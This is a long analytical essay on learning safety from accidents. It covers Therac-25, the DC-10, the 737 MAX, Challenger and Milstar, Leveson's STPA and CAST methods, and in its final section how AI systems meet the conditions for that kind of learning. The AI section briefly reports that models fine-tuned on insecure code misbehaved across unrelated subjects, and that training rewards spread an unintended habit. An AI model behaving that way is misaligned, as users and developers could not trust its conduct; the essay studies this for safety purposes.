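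Leveson writes in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that investigators settle on a "root cause" partly because it is a familiar kind of event and they know a cure for it. A bad switch was a tempting explanation for both reasons. Software was not, because AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them.

The claim of improvement then made the next overdose harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital's physicist later said the staff had ruled out an overdose partly because of the promised improvement.

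In March 1986 an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped and reported an underdose, because the overdose had overwhelmed its detectors. She pressed the key to proceed, and the patient died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found no fault. The hospital put it back into use on 7 April, and four days later it fatally injured another patient.

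The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had typed. They found the fault appeared only when she made the correction quickly. The computer took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and if the operator changed the treatment during that time, one part of the software kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable to the electron position.

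AECL prepared a correction for this error, but in January 1987 a different software error caused a second overdose at Yakima. The FDA then insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator had asked for one that November.

A physicist in Chicago found that the older Therac-20 had the same software error as the machine in Tyler. When new students typed in unusual ways, fuses blew, but the Therac-20's protective circuits prevented any overdose even though no one had diagnosed the error. Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting one error at a time was a mistake, because "there is always another software bug".

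### The DC-10 cargo door: a fix that was too weak

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin pushed part of the passenger floor down, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The pilots managed to land, and nobody died. The near miss showed the aircraft's maker, McDonnell Douglas, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) almost the whole sequence by which a door failure could destroy the aircraft.

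McDonnell Douglas already knew the door needed attention and had issued a service bulletin about it two weeks before. It issued two more by 3 July. The last, number 52-37, called for a support plate to stop anyone forcing the locking handle shut when the latches had not closed. Airlines had to follow FAA directives, but not these bulletins.

The FAA's regional office had begun preparing such a directive. According to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019), it would have covered the door and probably the unvented floor too. But the head of the FAA spoke with the president of the Douglas division, and they agreed that no far-reaching directive was needed.

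Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, warned in a memo that he expected aircraft losses unless the design changed. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's senior managers did not pass on his warning, because they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew of the problems.

McDonnell Douglas finished building a DC-10 for Turkish Airlines three months after issuing the bulletins. Its records listed the support plate as installed, but according to the FAA, investigators found that the door did not have one. Someone had also adjusted the lock pins wrongly. A worker could therefore pull the handle down with normal force, and the cockpit warning light would go out while the latches were still open. These findings appear in *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), a blog's copy of the inquiry's conclusions. On 3 March 1974 the door came off shortly after the aircraft left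 Paris, the floor collapsed and all 346 people on board died.

Three days later the FAA ordered airlines to make the door changes on every DC-10. If it had done so in 1972, inspectors might have noticed the missing plate, but the fix would still have depended on a worker installing a small part and adjusting the pins correctly. The changes also did nothing about the floor. Vents between the cabin and the hold would have let the pressure equalise, so that an aircraft could lose a door and still fly. The 1962 missile specification similarly ranked removing a hazard above relying on careful procedures.

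Certification may have made the problem harder to see. According to C. O. Miller, a documentary maker asked the FAA administrator after the Paris crash how he could still consider the door safe, and the administrator replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a fix that was too slow

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could activate it.

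Boeing quickly identified the software's role and began to change the software. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals on how to recognise the problem and switch off the automatic trim, the system that MCAS used to move the nose. Boeing and the FAA left the aircraft in service.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not changed. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing. By then a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, had crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the automatic trim but could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air.

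The estimate helps explain why the FAA waited, though it is easy to read as proof of recklessness. If the 15 crashes were spread over 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years each, there would be one crash every 14,400 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were flying that winter, so in 132 days they would have accumulated roughly 127 aircraft-years, which gives about a 1 in 100 chance of another crash. Waiting a few months for better software might have looked reasonable.

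However, by the same calculation, the first crash was just as unlikely. The MAX fleet had probably flown for only about 150 years in total before Lion Air, so by the FAA's rate the chance of a crash by then was about 1 in 100. The FAA had good reason to suspect that its estimate was much too low. A single crash can't establish the true rate, but it should have moved the FAA towards grounding the aircraft until Boeing had finished the fix.

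The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and did not let it fly again for 20 months. Some of that time went into a much wider review, but the delay shows how long a fleet may need to wait for a fix that regulators trust.

In February 1989, a cargo door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747 after the plane left Honolulu, and nine passengers died. FAA's *Boeing 747-122* notes that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, cited the lack of timely corrective action by Boeing and the FAA after an earlier door opening.

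### Challenger: a warning that became normal

The space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. From 1981, engineers who inspected the boosters after flights sometimes found that hot gas had damaged a ring. The design did not allow for any damage. But the joints had held, so engineers at NASA and the boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, analysed the damage and concluded that a limited amount was acceptable.

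In 1985, after more serious damage to the seals, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight that followed. Thiokol set up a team to improve the joint while the shuttle continued to fly with the old one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People notice a departure from what they expected, examine it and decide that they can accept it. The accepted departure then becomes the standard against which they judge the next one. Each step is small, and a successful flight seems to confirm that it was acceptable. Vaughan argues that most of the people involved were following NASA's rules. If she is right, the shuttle programme followed the fly-fix-fly loop of flying, inspecting, analysing and flying again, but drew the wrong conclusion from flights that ended safely.

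On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning, because the cold might stiffen the O-rings. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The temperature at launch was 36 degrees. A joint leaked, the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds and all seven astronauts died.

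The engineers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, which had launched on both warm and cold days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 degrees or above had damage, compared with all four flights at 63 degrees or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The evidence was already in NASA's records, but people had looked only at cases where something went wrong, a mistake Perrow warned about in accident investigations.

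Fixing the joint would not have changed these habits. Leveson lists poor problem reporting, a lack of trend analysis and a safety programme that had gone "silent" among the wider flaws. She sees similar flaws in the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank hit the wing. Foam had also hit shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had again come to accept it.

### Milstar: counting only past trouble

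The Milstar launch failed because of a mistyped constant. According to the accident report, which Leveson quotes, quality engineers at the contractor, Lockheed Martin, had based their risk analysis only on problems seen on past launches, not on which steps the mission depended on. They checked only that the form approving the constants had the right signatures.

The engineer who prepared the flight file had to combine more than 700 constants from different sources. He could not find one of the original electronic files, so he chose another and typed five values by hand, one of them wrongly. A second engineer compared the printout with the correct list by eye, but the numbers were in different formats, and he missed the error.

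Lockheed Martin's test laboratory and an independent checking company could both have caught the wrong constant, which belonged to a filter that the satellite did not need. Each used standard or simulated values instead of those in the flight file, because its staff believed that their equipment could not test the real ones. They learned after the loss that it could, and that a test with the real values would have exposed the error.

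The Air Force's Titan office had also halved its support for monitoring software development since 1994, leaving fewer people to do it. According to Leveson, the office did this because it considered the software "mature, stable" and thought it "had not experienced problems in the past". By the rule of three, however, even 20 launches without a problem would rule out only failure rates above about 15 per cent.

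A week before the launch, an engineer at Cape Canaveral noticed that the measured roll rates were much too low and left a voicemail for colleagues in Denver. They decided that a recent change to the flight file explained the difference, without speaking to her or asking for a printout of the data. On the day of the launch, another engineer checked the gyroscopes, but the checking program used default constants and found no problem. The tests were already showing the effects of the mistake, so the loss was not only a failure to imagine a new kind of mistake.

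### Bad practice or a bad method

A defender of fly-fix-fly can argue that these organisations practised it badly. AECL didn't follow up the physicist's first call properly, the FAA abandoned its own directive, and Lockheed Martin's engineers didn't pursue a strange reading. People in or close to the process had often proposed something better before the worst accident. On this view, the remedy is to investigate competently and make repairs promptly, and airlines that investigate minor incidents carefully show that this is possible.

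Hazard analysis can also be done badly. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25, drawn up two years before the first overdose, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no justification. Comparing only the best hazard analyses with the worst cases of fly-fix-fly would be unfair.

But we should expect the causes of the bad practice to recur. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whom Leveson quotes, argued that people create the conditions for accidents through ordinary work as they respond to "the standing request to be more productive and less costly". No single decision uses up the safety margin. If the mistake that set off the accident had not happened, another would probably have caused one later.

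Three months before controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998, ground software problems had forced the spacecraft into an emergency mode. Someone recommended a full review of the software and procedures, but managers gave other tasks priority, and the review had not happened by the time of the loss. Staff had also become overconfident because they had recovered from the earlier emergencies.

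This kind of pressure is especially damaging to fly-fix-fly because the hardest decisions come after the product is in service. By then, admitting a fault may mean lawsuits, lost sales or a grounded fleet, and the manufacturer usually has the most influence over the diagnosis. Hazard analysts also face deadlines and budgets, but they can propose a change while it is still inexpensive to make. However, their warnings are easier to ignore than an accident. The FAA acted on the DC-10 within three days of the Paris crash, but engineers' memos had not led to such action.

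The number of accidents a fault causes depends on how often organisations get the repair right. Suppose that after each accident an organisation has a probability *s* of finding and installing an adequate fix before the fault causes another. The fault will then cause 1/*s* accidents on average, including the first. That is about 1.1 accidents if *s* is 90 per cent and 3.3 if it is 30 per cent. A company can live with either figure when the accidents are small, but the first accident happens even if every repair works.

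We cannot tell from these five cases how large *s* usually is, because they are famous for repairs that failed or came too late. Books are rarely written about faults that engineers corrected the first time. However, at least one industry had trouble even noticing its accidents. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the US government's audit office finding that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. At the time of the Therac-25 overdoses, only manufacturers and importers had to report such incidents. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

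If schedule pressure makes poor practice common, the people who gain from a quick return to service should not be the only ones who decide whether a fix is adequate. In March 1987, users of the Therac-25 met with its maker, AECL, and with US and Canadian regulators to review all six overdoses. According to Gordon Symonds, a Canadian regulator, they agreed within a day on what to do. The first overdose had happened 21 months earlier, and for much of that time AECL had been telling hospitals that it knew of no others.

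## Leveson's alternative: safety as a problem of control

The engineers who built the Therac-25 looked for a bad switch because they assumed an accident starts with something broken. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that most of the tools safety engineers use are 50 to 70 years old and rest on the same assumption. Her alternative, an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to inadequate control of a system's behaviour. A broken part can cause a loss of control, but so can a wrong instruction, a missing gauge or an untrained operator. Engineers apply the model through a method called STPA to look for hazards before an accident, and investigators apply it through another called CAST afterwards.

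### Constraints, controllers and feedback

A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that keeps a system out of hazardous states. Leveson's examples include that the power must never be on while the access door to a high-voltage source is open, and that the public health system must not expose people to contaminated water. Each constraint needs something to enforce it, which she calls a controller. A controller can be a person, a computer program, a company or a government agency.

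Controllers form a hierarchy. A regulator sets rules for a company, the company's managers train and instruct the operators, the operators give commands to software, and the software moves the valves. Each level sends control actions down and receives feedback through reports, inspections or instrument readings. Leveson took this model from systems theory, which scientists developed from the 1930s to study properties that belong to a whole and not to its parts, such as the shape of an apple, which its cells do not have. She argues that safety is also a property of the whole system.

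Every controller also needs a model of the thing it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. An operator's process model is what the operator thinks is happening, and a program's is the set of values it has stored. Many accidents happen because the model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling while believing the relief valve was shut, and the Mars Polar Lander's software stopped the engines after recording a touchdown that had not happened. Both actions would have been sensible if the models had been right.

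A weakness of STAMP as a theory is that we can describe almost any accident as a case of inadequate control, so it is hard to imagine one that would prove the model wrong. Its value depends on whether it helps engineers choose better places to look for hazards. Leveson also defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures, so a manager gets no number for comparing one danger with another.

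### A chemical reactor whose computer followed its instructions

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes an accident at a chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. One day, when the computer had just added catalyst and was beginning to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve into the air.

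John Thomas, Leveson's colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-author of the STPA handbook, uses the same kind of reactor in a teaching exercise that shows how the four steps of STPA work.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, Thomas lists two losses for the reactor: deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. The hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, for example that the plant must never release the chemical.

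They then draw the control structure. The operators start and stop the process through the computer, the computer opens and closes the catalyst and water valves, and signals about the plant's state come back. Above the operators are the managers who trained them and the engineers who wrote the computer's requirements.

In the third step, the analysts ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) lists four possibilities, which the table applies to two of the computer's commands.

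| | Increase the cooling water | Open the catalyst valve |
|---|---|---|
| **The computer does not give the command** | The reaction runs with too little cooling | The plant makes nothing |
| **It gives the command when that is unsafe** | The reactor may be too cold to make the product | The reaction starts without enough water |
| **It gives the command too early, too late or out of order** | The water arrives after the reactor has overheated | The catalyst goes in before the water is at full flow |
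| **It stops the command too soon** | The flow stays partway up while the catalyst reacts | The batch gets too little catalyst |

The accident is in the bottom row, because the computer began to increase the water and stopped too soon. An analyst could find this danger without thinking of gearbox oil.

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe action. The computer's process model might wrongly show the water valve as fully open, perhaps because it records the command sent and not the valve's position, so the computer stops increasing the flow. (The light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in this way.) The valve might stick, which is an ordinary failure. Or the computer might be following an instruction to leave everything as it is, which is reasonable while the reactor runs steadily but not just after the catalyst goes in, so the analysts need to check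 the requirements for when that instruction would be dangerous. One solution is to require the computer to establish full water flow before it can open the catalyst valve, and to keep the water flowing whatever else goes wrong.

An investigator looking for a broken part would have found a gearbox low on oil. Refilling it would have achieved little, because the same instruction applied to every fault signal in the plant.

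Pereira and colleagues, who used the method on American missile defences, say it shows analysts what to consider and when they have finished. Fault trees do neither, because their contents depend on what the analyst thinks of. The claim is true of the third step. A computer that opens and closes two valves has four commands, with four questions about each, so there are 16 questions to answer. But the list is only as complete as the diagram, and analysts have no similar rule for knowing when they have found all the scenarios. The right scenario is also easy to find when we already know how the accident happened.

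### Learning more from an accident with CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) uses the same control structure to investigate accidents. The investigator asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time and why the controllers above it did not prevent the problem.

Leveson developed her alternative partly because investigators have no good rule for where to stop tracing causes. After a friendly-fire shootdown in Iraq's no-fly zone in 1994, the official report listed, among the events leading to the loss, that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the zone's radio frequency. This made the pilots look partly responsible. According to an independent account, however, the commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from the rule to reduce a different danger, so the pilots were following orders. An organisation that stopped at the official version might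 retrain its pilots instead of looking at how its commanders approve exemptions.

Leveson's fullest recent example is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The catalyst and the ethylbenzene reacted unexpectedly and produced gas. To keep liquid out of the flare, a protection system then closed the gas outlet, trapping the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. Until then, the safety equipment had worked as its designers intended.

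The operators had increased the heat when it was already too high and had not responded to alarms. But they had no training in starting up the plant, they expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising. They were following work instructions that had been written by operators without the necessary experience and had not been reviewed by a safety expert. Like the designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell plants without an explosion.

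A better start-up procedure would protect this reactor and a few like it, but repeating the safety tests whenever a material changes would help a whole industry. Leveson's main proposed change to fly-fix-fly is that engineers write down the assumptions behind a design and monitor them, so that they treat a new catalyst recipe as a warning long before anything leaks. She still wants people to study accidents, but she wants them to correct the controls that allowed an accident as well as its immediate cause.

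The Moerdijk analysis does not prove that CAST finds more than a good ordinary investigation. Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's published report, which she praises for going beyond a list of failures. She could only guess at some of management's reasons, because the report did not give them.

The accident also suggests a limit to STPA. The *STPA Handbook* claims that the method can find, early in development, the "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously discovered only in operation. But analysts who shared the general belief about the catalyst would probably have left the reaction out of their scenarios. At best, they could have recorded the belief as something to check again. The evidence that it had become false came from incidents at other plants, so hazard analysis still needed lessons from operation.

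### Who compared the methods, and how

The US Missile Defense Agency was one of the first organisations to use STPA on a real system. The agency was combining sensors, radars and interceptors from separate programmes, and wanted to know whether the combined system might launch an interceptor by mistake. Pereira was the agency's safety officer for the system. Lee and Howard worked for Safeware Engineering, which Lee had started with Leveson.

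Their paper illustrates the work with a fictional interceptor. Operators could set the system to stop treating a target as active after a period without radar contact, after its predicted impact, or after a confirmed interception. If an operator turned off all three options, old targets would stay active forever. Even if no part had failed, an accidental "weapons free" command would then allow the launch station to fire with nothing to shoot at.

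According to Lee, the real components also worked well separately but had problems together. The agency used the results to plan corrections. But no other team analysed the combined system with a different method, so this application of STPA was not a comparison of methods.

In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) applied STPA to TCAS, the collision warning device for aircraft, and compared the results with a fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had drawn up for the FAA. She chose TCAS partly because the fault tree was first-rate, and she found her own analysis more complete. But she had invented the method, performed the new analysis and judged the result herself.

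The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, compared STPA with fault trees and other established methods. One test used a system that injects coolant into a reactor at high pressure. According to *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, this was a blind study of which methods could identify an accident, so the analysts were not given the answer. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, reports that STPA identified the problem. He may have been close to the study, since the attendance list from an NRC meeting with EPRI names him as an EPRI representative.

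EPRI found that no single method, including STPA, was enough for digital systems, and Sandia National Laboratories later combined STPA with fault trees. This conflicts with the claim in *STPA Primer*, a 2013 guide by the method's developers, that STPA finds every cause other techniques find and more.

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, then tested whether its own staff could use the method. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops attended by 59 people, from summer hires to staff with more than 20 years' experience. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analysed two real nuclear systems without knowing that each had a flaw that had caused trouble in service. Every group found real flaws that the original design teams had overlooked. Thomas ran the exercises,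 answered questions about the method and reviewed the results. No parallel group used another method.

The most useful comparison comes from a fertiliser plant. Before it opened, a team carried out a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which experts ask what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature in the design departed from its intended value. The team listed 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down, and the plant later had a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team found the cause using only the earlier design information, without knowing about the fire. According to Leveson, the STPA team had less than half as many people and less than half as much time as the HAZOP team. Thomas appears to have co-written the study.

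### Why these results favour STPA

The NRC and fertiliser trials have the same bias. The researchers chose systems because an accident or a costly event had exposed a flaw that conventional analysis had missed, so the comparisons could not favour the older methods.

Suppose a group of designs contains 100 serious flaws, of which conventional analysis finds 90 and STPA finds 80. If the two methods miss flaws independently, STPA would find eight of the ten that conventional analysis missed. A trial that used only those ten would show STPA finding eight flaws and conventional analysis none, although STPA finds fewer overall. That result would support using both methods, which together would find 98 of the 100 flaws. To decide which method is better on its own, researchers would have to choose the systems before anyone knew their flaws, have separate teams analyse them, and count false alarms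 as well as discoveries.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) avoided this problem. It compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part can fail and trace the consequences. The 21 participants were students at the University of Stuttgart whom the researchers had trained in tutorials. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements, but it took the longest. Leveson reports that STPA costs less than other methods in industry, particularly once people have experience. Both could be true, since beginners are slow, but the experiment didn't test professionals.

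Results also depend on who does the analysis. NRC staff wrote that they did not have a good understanding of what affects the quality of an STPA analysis, and needed experience to learn how much it varied with the team's competence. The most consistent results came from groups of about four or more. Participants valued having an expert on hand, and a full training course takes 80 hours. The older methods have this problem too. Researchers could measure the variation between teams by giving several of them the same design and comparing their lists of hazards.

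None of these studies shows that STPA reduces accidents, and neither does its wide use in aviation, defence and car making or its inclusion in guidance from standards bodies in several industries. A direct test would be very difficult. If STPA halved the accident rate, researchers comparing two equal groups of plants, one with it and one without, would need to see about 70 accidents in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Industries that can afford careful hazard analysis rarely have that many comparable accidents. The benefits of system safety as a whole are similarly hard to prove.

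In 2022 a panel at the NRC discussed whether there was enough evidence that hazard analysis could find the dangers in nuclear automation, according to the programme for the NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation*. Birla (2024) reported that the agency still wanted to build the capability to review analyses based on STPA. Leveson writes that very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP, and that the STPA teams in many of the published comparisons were inexperienced.

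### Hollnagel and learning from success

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel thinks people should learn from much more than accidents and hazards. In his 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II*, he calls the usual approach, which concentrates on what goes wrong, Safety-I. Safety-II would add the study of what goes right. He thinks people usually succeed because they adjust their work to conditions the designers did not foresee, and that the same adjustments sometimes lead to accidents. If one operation in 10,000 ends badly, investigators who study only that one learn nothing from how people managed the other 9,999.

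Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replied that Hollnagel had invented the approach he was attacking. In 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed, as he implied engineers did, that designers could foresee everything. She also accused him of confusing worker safety with the safety of engineered systems, which is a separate field. Industries handle safety very differently, and aerospace and defence engineers had been designing hazards out since the 1950s. She calls that tradition, with her own extensions, Safety-III. She thinks Safety-II would be "a giant step backward" because it relies on operators to cope with problems that engineers should have removed.

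Leveson is right that Safety-I leaves out the discipline that grew from the missile programmes, but her own account of traditional safety engineering is not very different from Hollnagel's. In the 2026 paper she writes that the traditional tools treat preventing component failures as the goal, which also simplifies a varied field. She rejects Hollnagel's claim that Safety-I makes safety compete with productivity, because accidents are so costly that preventing them usually helps a business. That may be true over decades, but AECL, NASA and the managers of the SOHO spacecraft all put off safety work while they had other things to finish.

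The *Challenger* investigation supports part of Hollnagel's case, because the effect of cold on the O-rings became clear only when investigators included the flights without damage. People therefore need to examine successes as well as count them.

Leveson and Hollnagel agree more than their argument suggests. Her plan to monitor a design's assumptions is, like his approach, a way to learn before anything goes wrong, and she complains that he spends 200 pages attacking current practices and then recommends keeping them. They differ mainly on what to do with what they learn. At Moerdijk, someone watching earlier start-ups in Hollnagel's way might have noticed that operators treated alarms as normal and had to write their own instructions. Leveson would have wanted the plant to show operators how fast the temperature was rising and to stop automatically when the temperature rose too far. A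 company could do both, but she worries that studying the operators would take money and attention away from redesigning the plant.

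## How far AI systems meet the conditions for learning from accidents

Leveson and Hollnagel both want engineers to learn more before anything goes wrong, but AI developers still learn a great deal from what happens after release. How safe this is depends on the five conditions that separate airliners from missiles: the design is stable, the harm is tolerable, there are enough accidents to learn from, their causes can be found, and there is time to fix them.

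How far an AI system meets these conditions also depends on how people use it. A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an AI agent takes actions itself, such as sending email or running programs, and may work with other agents.

### A new model every four months

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the company's Claude models and the dates on which it withdraws them. Most of the models' names contain a date that falls shortly before their release. Sonnet, the middle-sized model, changed three times in a year:

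| Model | Date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 141 |

In the same twelve months Anthropic also brought out Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5.

Suppose a Sonnet model holds a million conversations a day for 121 days, the average interval, without a serious accident. By the rule of three, this record rules out only accident rates above about 1 in 40 million conversations. If the next model has the same accident rate and the same number of users, its users could still suffer three serious accidents on average before Anthropic replaces it. Heavier use doesn't help, because ten times as many conversations would make the bound ten times lower, but the next model would also hold ten times as many. At any level of use,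 a clean record over a model's whole life therefore cannot exclude about nine serious accidents a year.

The next model is also a different system, so strictly speaking its record starts again at zero, like that of a repaired self-driving car.

A new model does inherit a lot from the old one, though. OpenAI reported that its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins began with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and became noticeable during tests of GPT-5.5, released the following April. The company traced the habit to rewards it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose effects had spread beyond that personality. If a habit like this can persist through several releases, good behaviour presumably can too.

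But it is hard to know in advance what will carry over. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models further on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then misbehaved on many unrelated subjects. The parts of a neural network are not separate in the way a car's radio and brakes are, so even minor retraining might change something important.

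Boeing relied too much on an old record when it developed the 737 MAX. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), it argued to regulators that the new flight software's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence, but the MAX's version had key differences from the tanker's.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, think AI companies are making a similar mistake. They argue that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model, and they recommend that developers produce new safety evidence for every generation. This recommendation follows from the statistics, so it is sound whether or not companies are drifting in this way. Their evidence of drift is weaker. For example, they cite safety researchers' public resignations as a sign that warnings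 may not reach decision-makers, but managers may have heard the warnings and rejected them.

In one respect AI is more stable than some older technology, because developers usually don't change a model after releasing it. In early 2026 Anthropic promised not to retire Sonnet 4.5 before 29 September 2026, so a customer could keep the same model for a year. Some industrial controllers of the 1970s and 1980s adjusted themselves as they ran. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, explain that such a controller could work well for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate. The steady running reassured operators, but it gave the controller too little information to keep its settings accurate, so they drifted.

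Large internet companies also show that a service can change constantly and remain reliable. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, a discipline developed by engineers at Google, in which managers decide in advance how much failure they will accept. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features. They also investigate each failure. Fly-fix-fly works well here because outages are easy to notice and short ones are tolerable.

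### Many errors, mostly small

AI systems easily produce enough errors to study, a condition that missiles did not meet. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If each has one conversation a week, a fault that appears once in ten million conversations will appear about 90 times a week. Testers who tried 100,000 conversations before release would have had a 1 per cent chance of seeing it.

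Somebody still has to notice and report the failure. If one affected user in a hundred complains, the company receives about one such complaint a week among all its other complaints. The public record is much smaller. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, contained 92 incidents when Williams and Yampolskiy examined it. They found malicious intent in only eight, so most were accidents.

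Testers can also find rare faults by looking for them deliberately. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system under disturbances chosen to make it fail and found failures that random disturbances would hardly ever have caused.

Most chatbot errors do little harm, and a person can often ignore a bad answer. For other uses, Williams and Yampolskiy suggest estimating the worst case by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI component. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, mostly to furniture and itself. Later, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. In a footnote, they concede that this was worse than they had thought possible.

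Their method gives a much larger figure for an agent that can use a company's bank account, because the agent could do anything a thief with the same access could do. An error by such an agent may still be small, but the company cannot count on that.

### Causes without a parts list

An engineer could have found the Mars Polar Lander's flaw by comparing two specifications. A large language model has no equivalent documents. Its developers can write down how they want it to behave, but training sets its internal numbers, and developers can rarely identify the ones responsible for a particular behaviour. Investigators therefore cannot check the model part by part against a specification.

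In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists several possible sources of an error, including a faulty sensor, bias in the training data, deliberately misleading input and a computer virus. It may be unclear which of them was responsible. He adds that people may not recognise a near miss because they don't know what one would look like. A model that almost gave dangerous advice may have produced an ordinary answer.

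Investigators can often replay an AI system's error, which is a great advantage. A company that has kept the input and the model version can rerun them as often as it likes. JPL had no flight data from its lander, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault that burned the patient in Hamilton. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one replay may not be enough. If the error occurs once in 200 attempts, investigators need about 600 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. They can then remove parts of the input to find which part triggers it.

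Replaying an error shows investigators what set it off but not why training produced it. Developers can sometimes find that reason too, as OpenAI did with the goblins. An agent's error is harder to replay because investigators must also recreate the websites, files and other agents it dealt with.

Outside researchers lose some of this advantage when a company retires a model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retires old models because keeping them available is costly and complex, and acknowledges that retiring them limits research. Anthropic has promised to keep the models' weights, the numbers set during training, so its own staff should still be able to run them.

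Asking the system to explain itself is less reliable. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a program that explained a simulated household robot's failures in plain language. Its explanations were right about 90 per cent of the time and helped inexperienced users fix the problem. But they warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than none, as conflicting pressure gauges were at Three Mile Island. They also cite experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been separated, in which the left hemisphere confidently invented reasons for what the right one had done.

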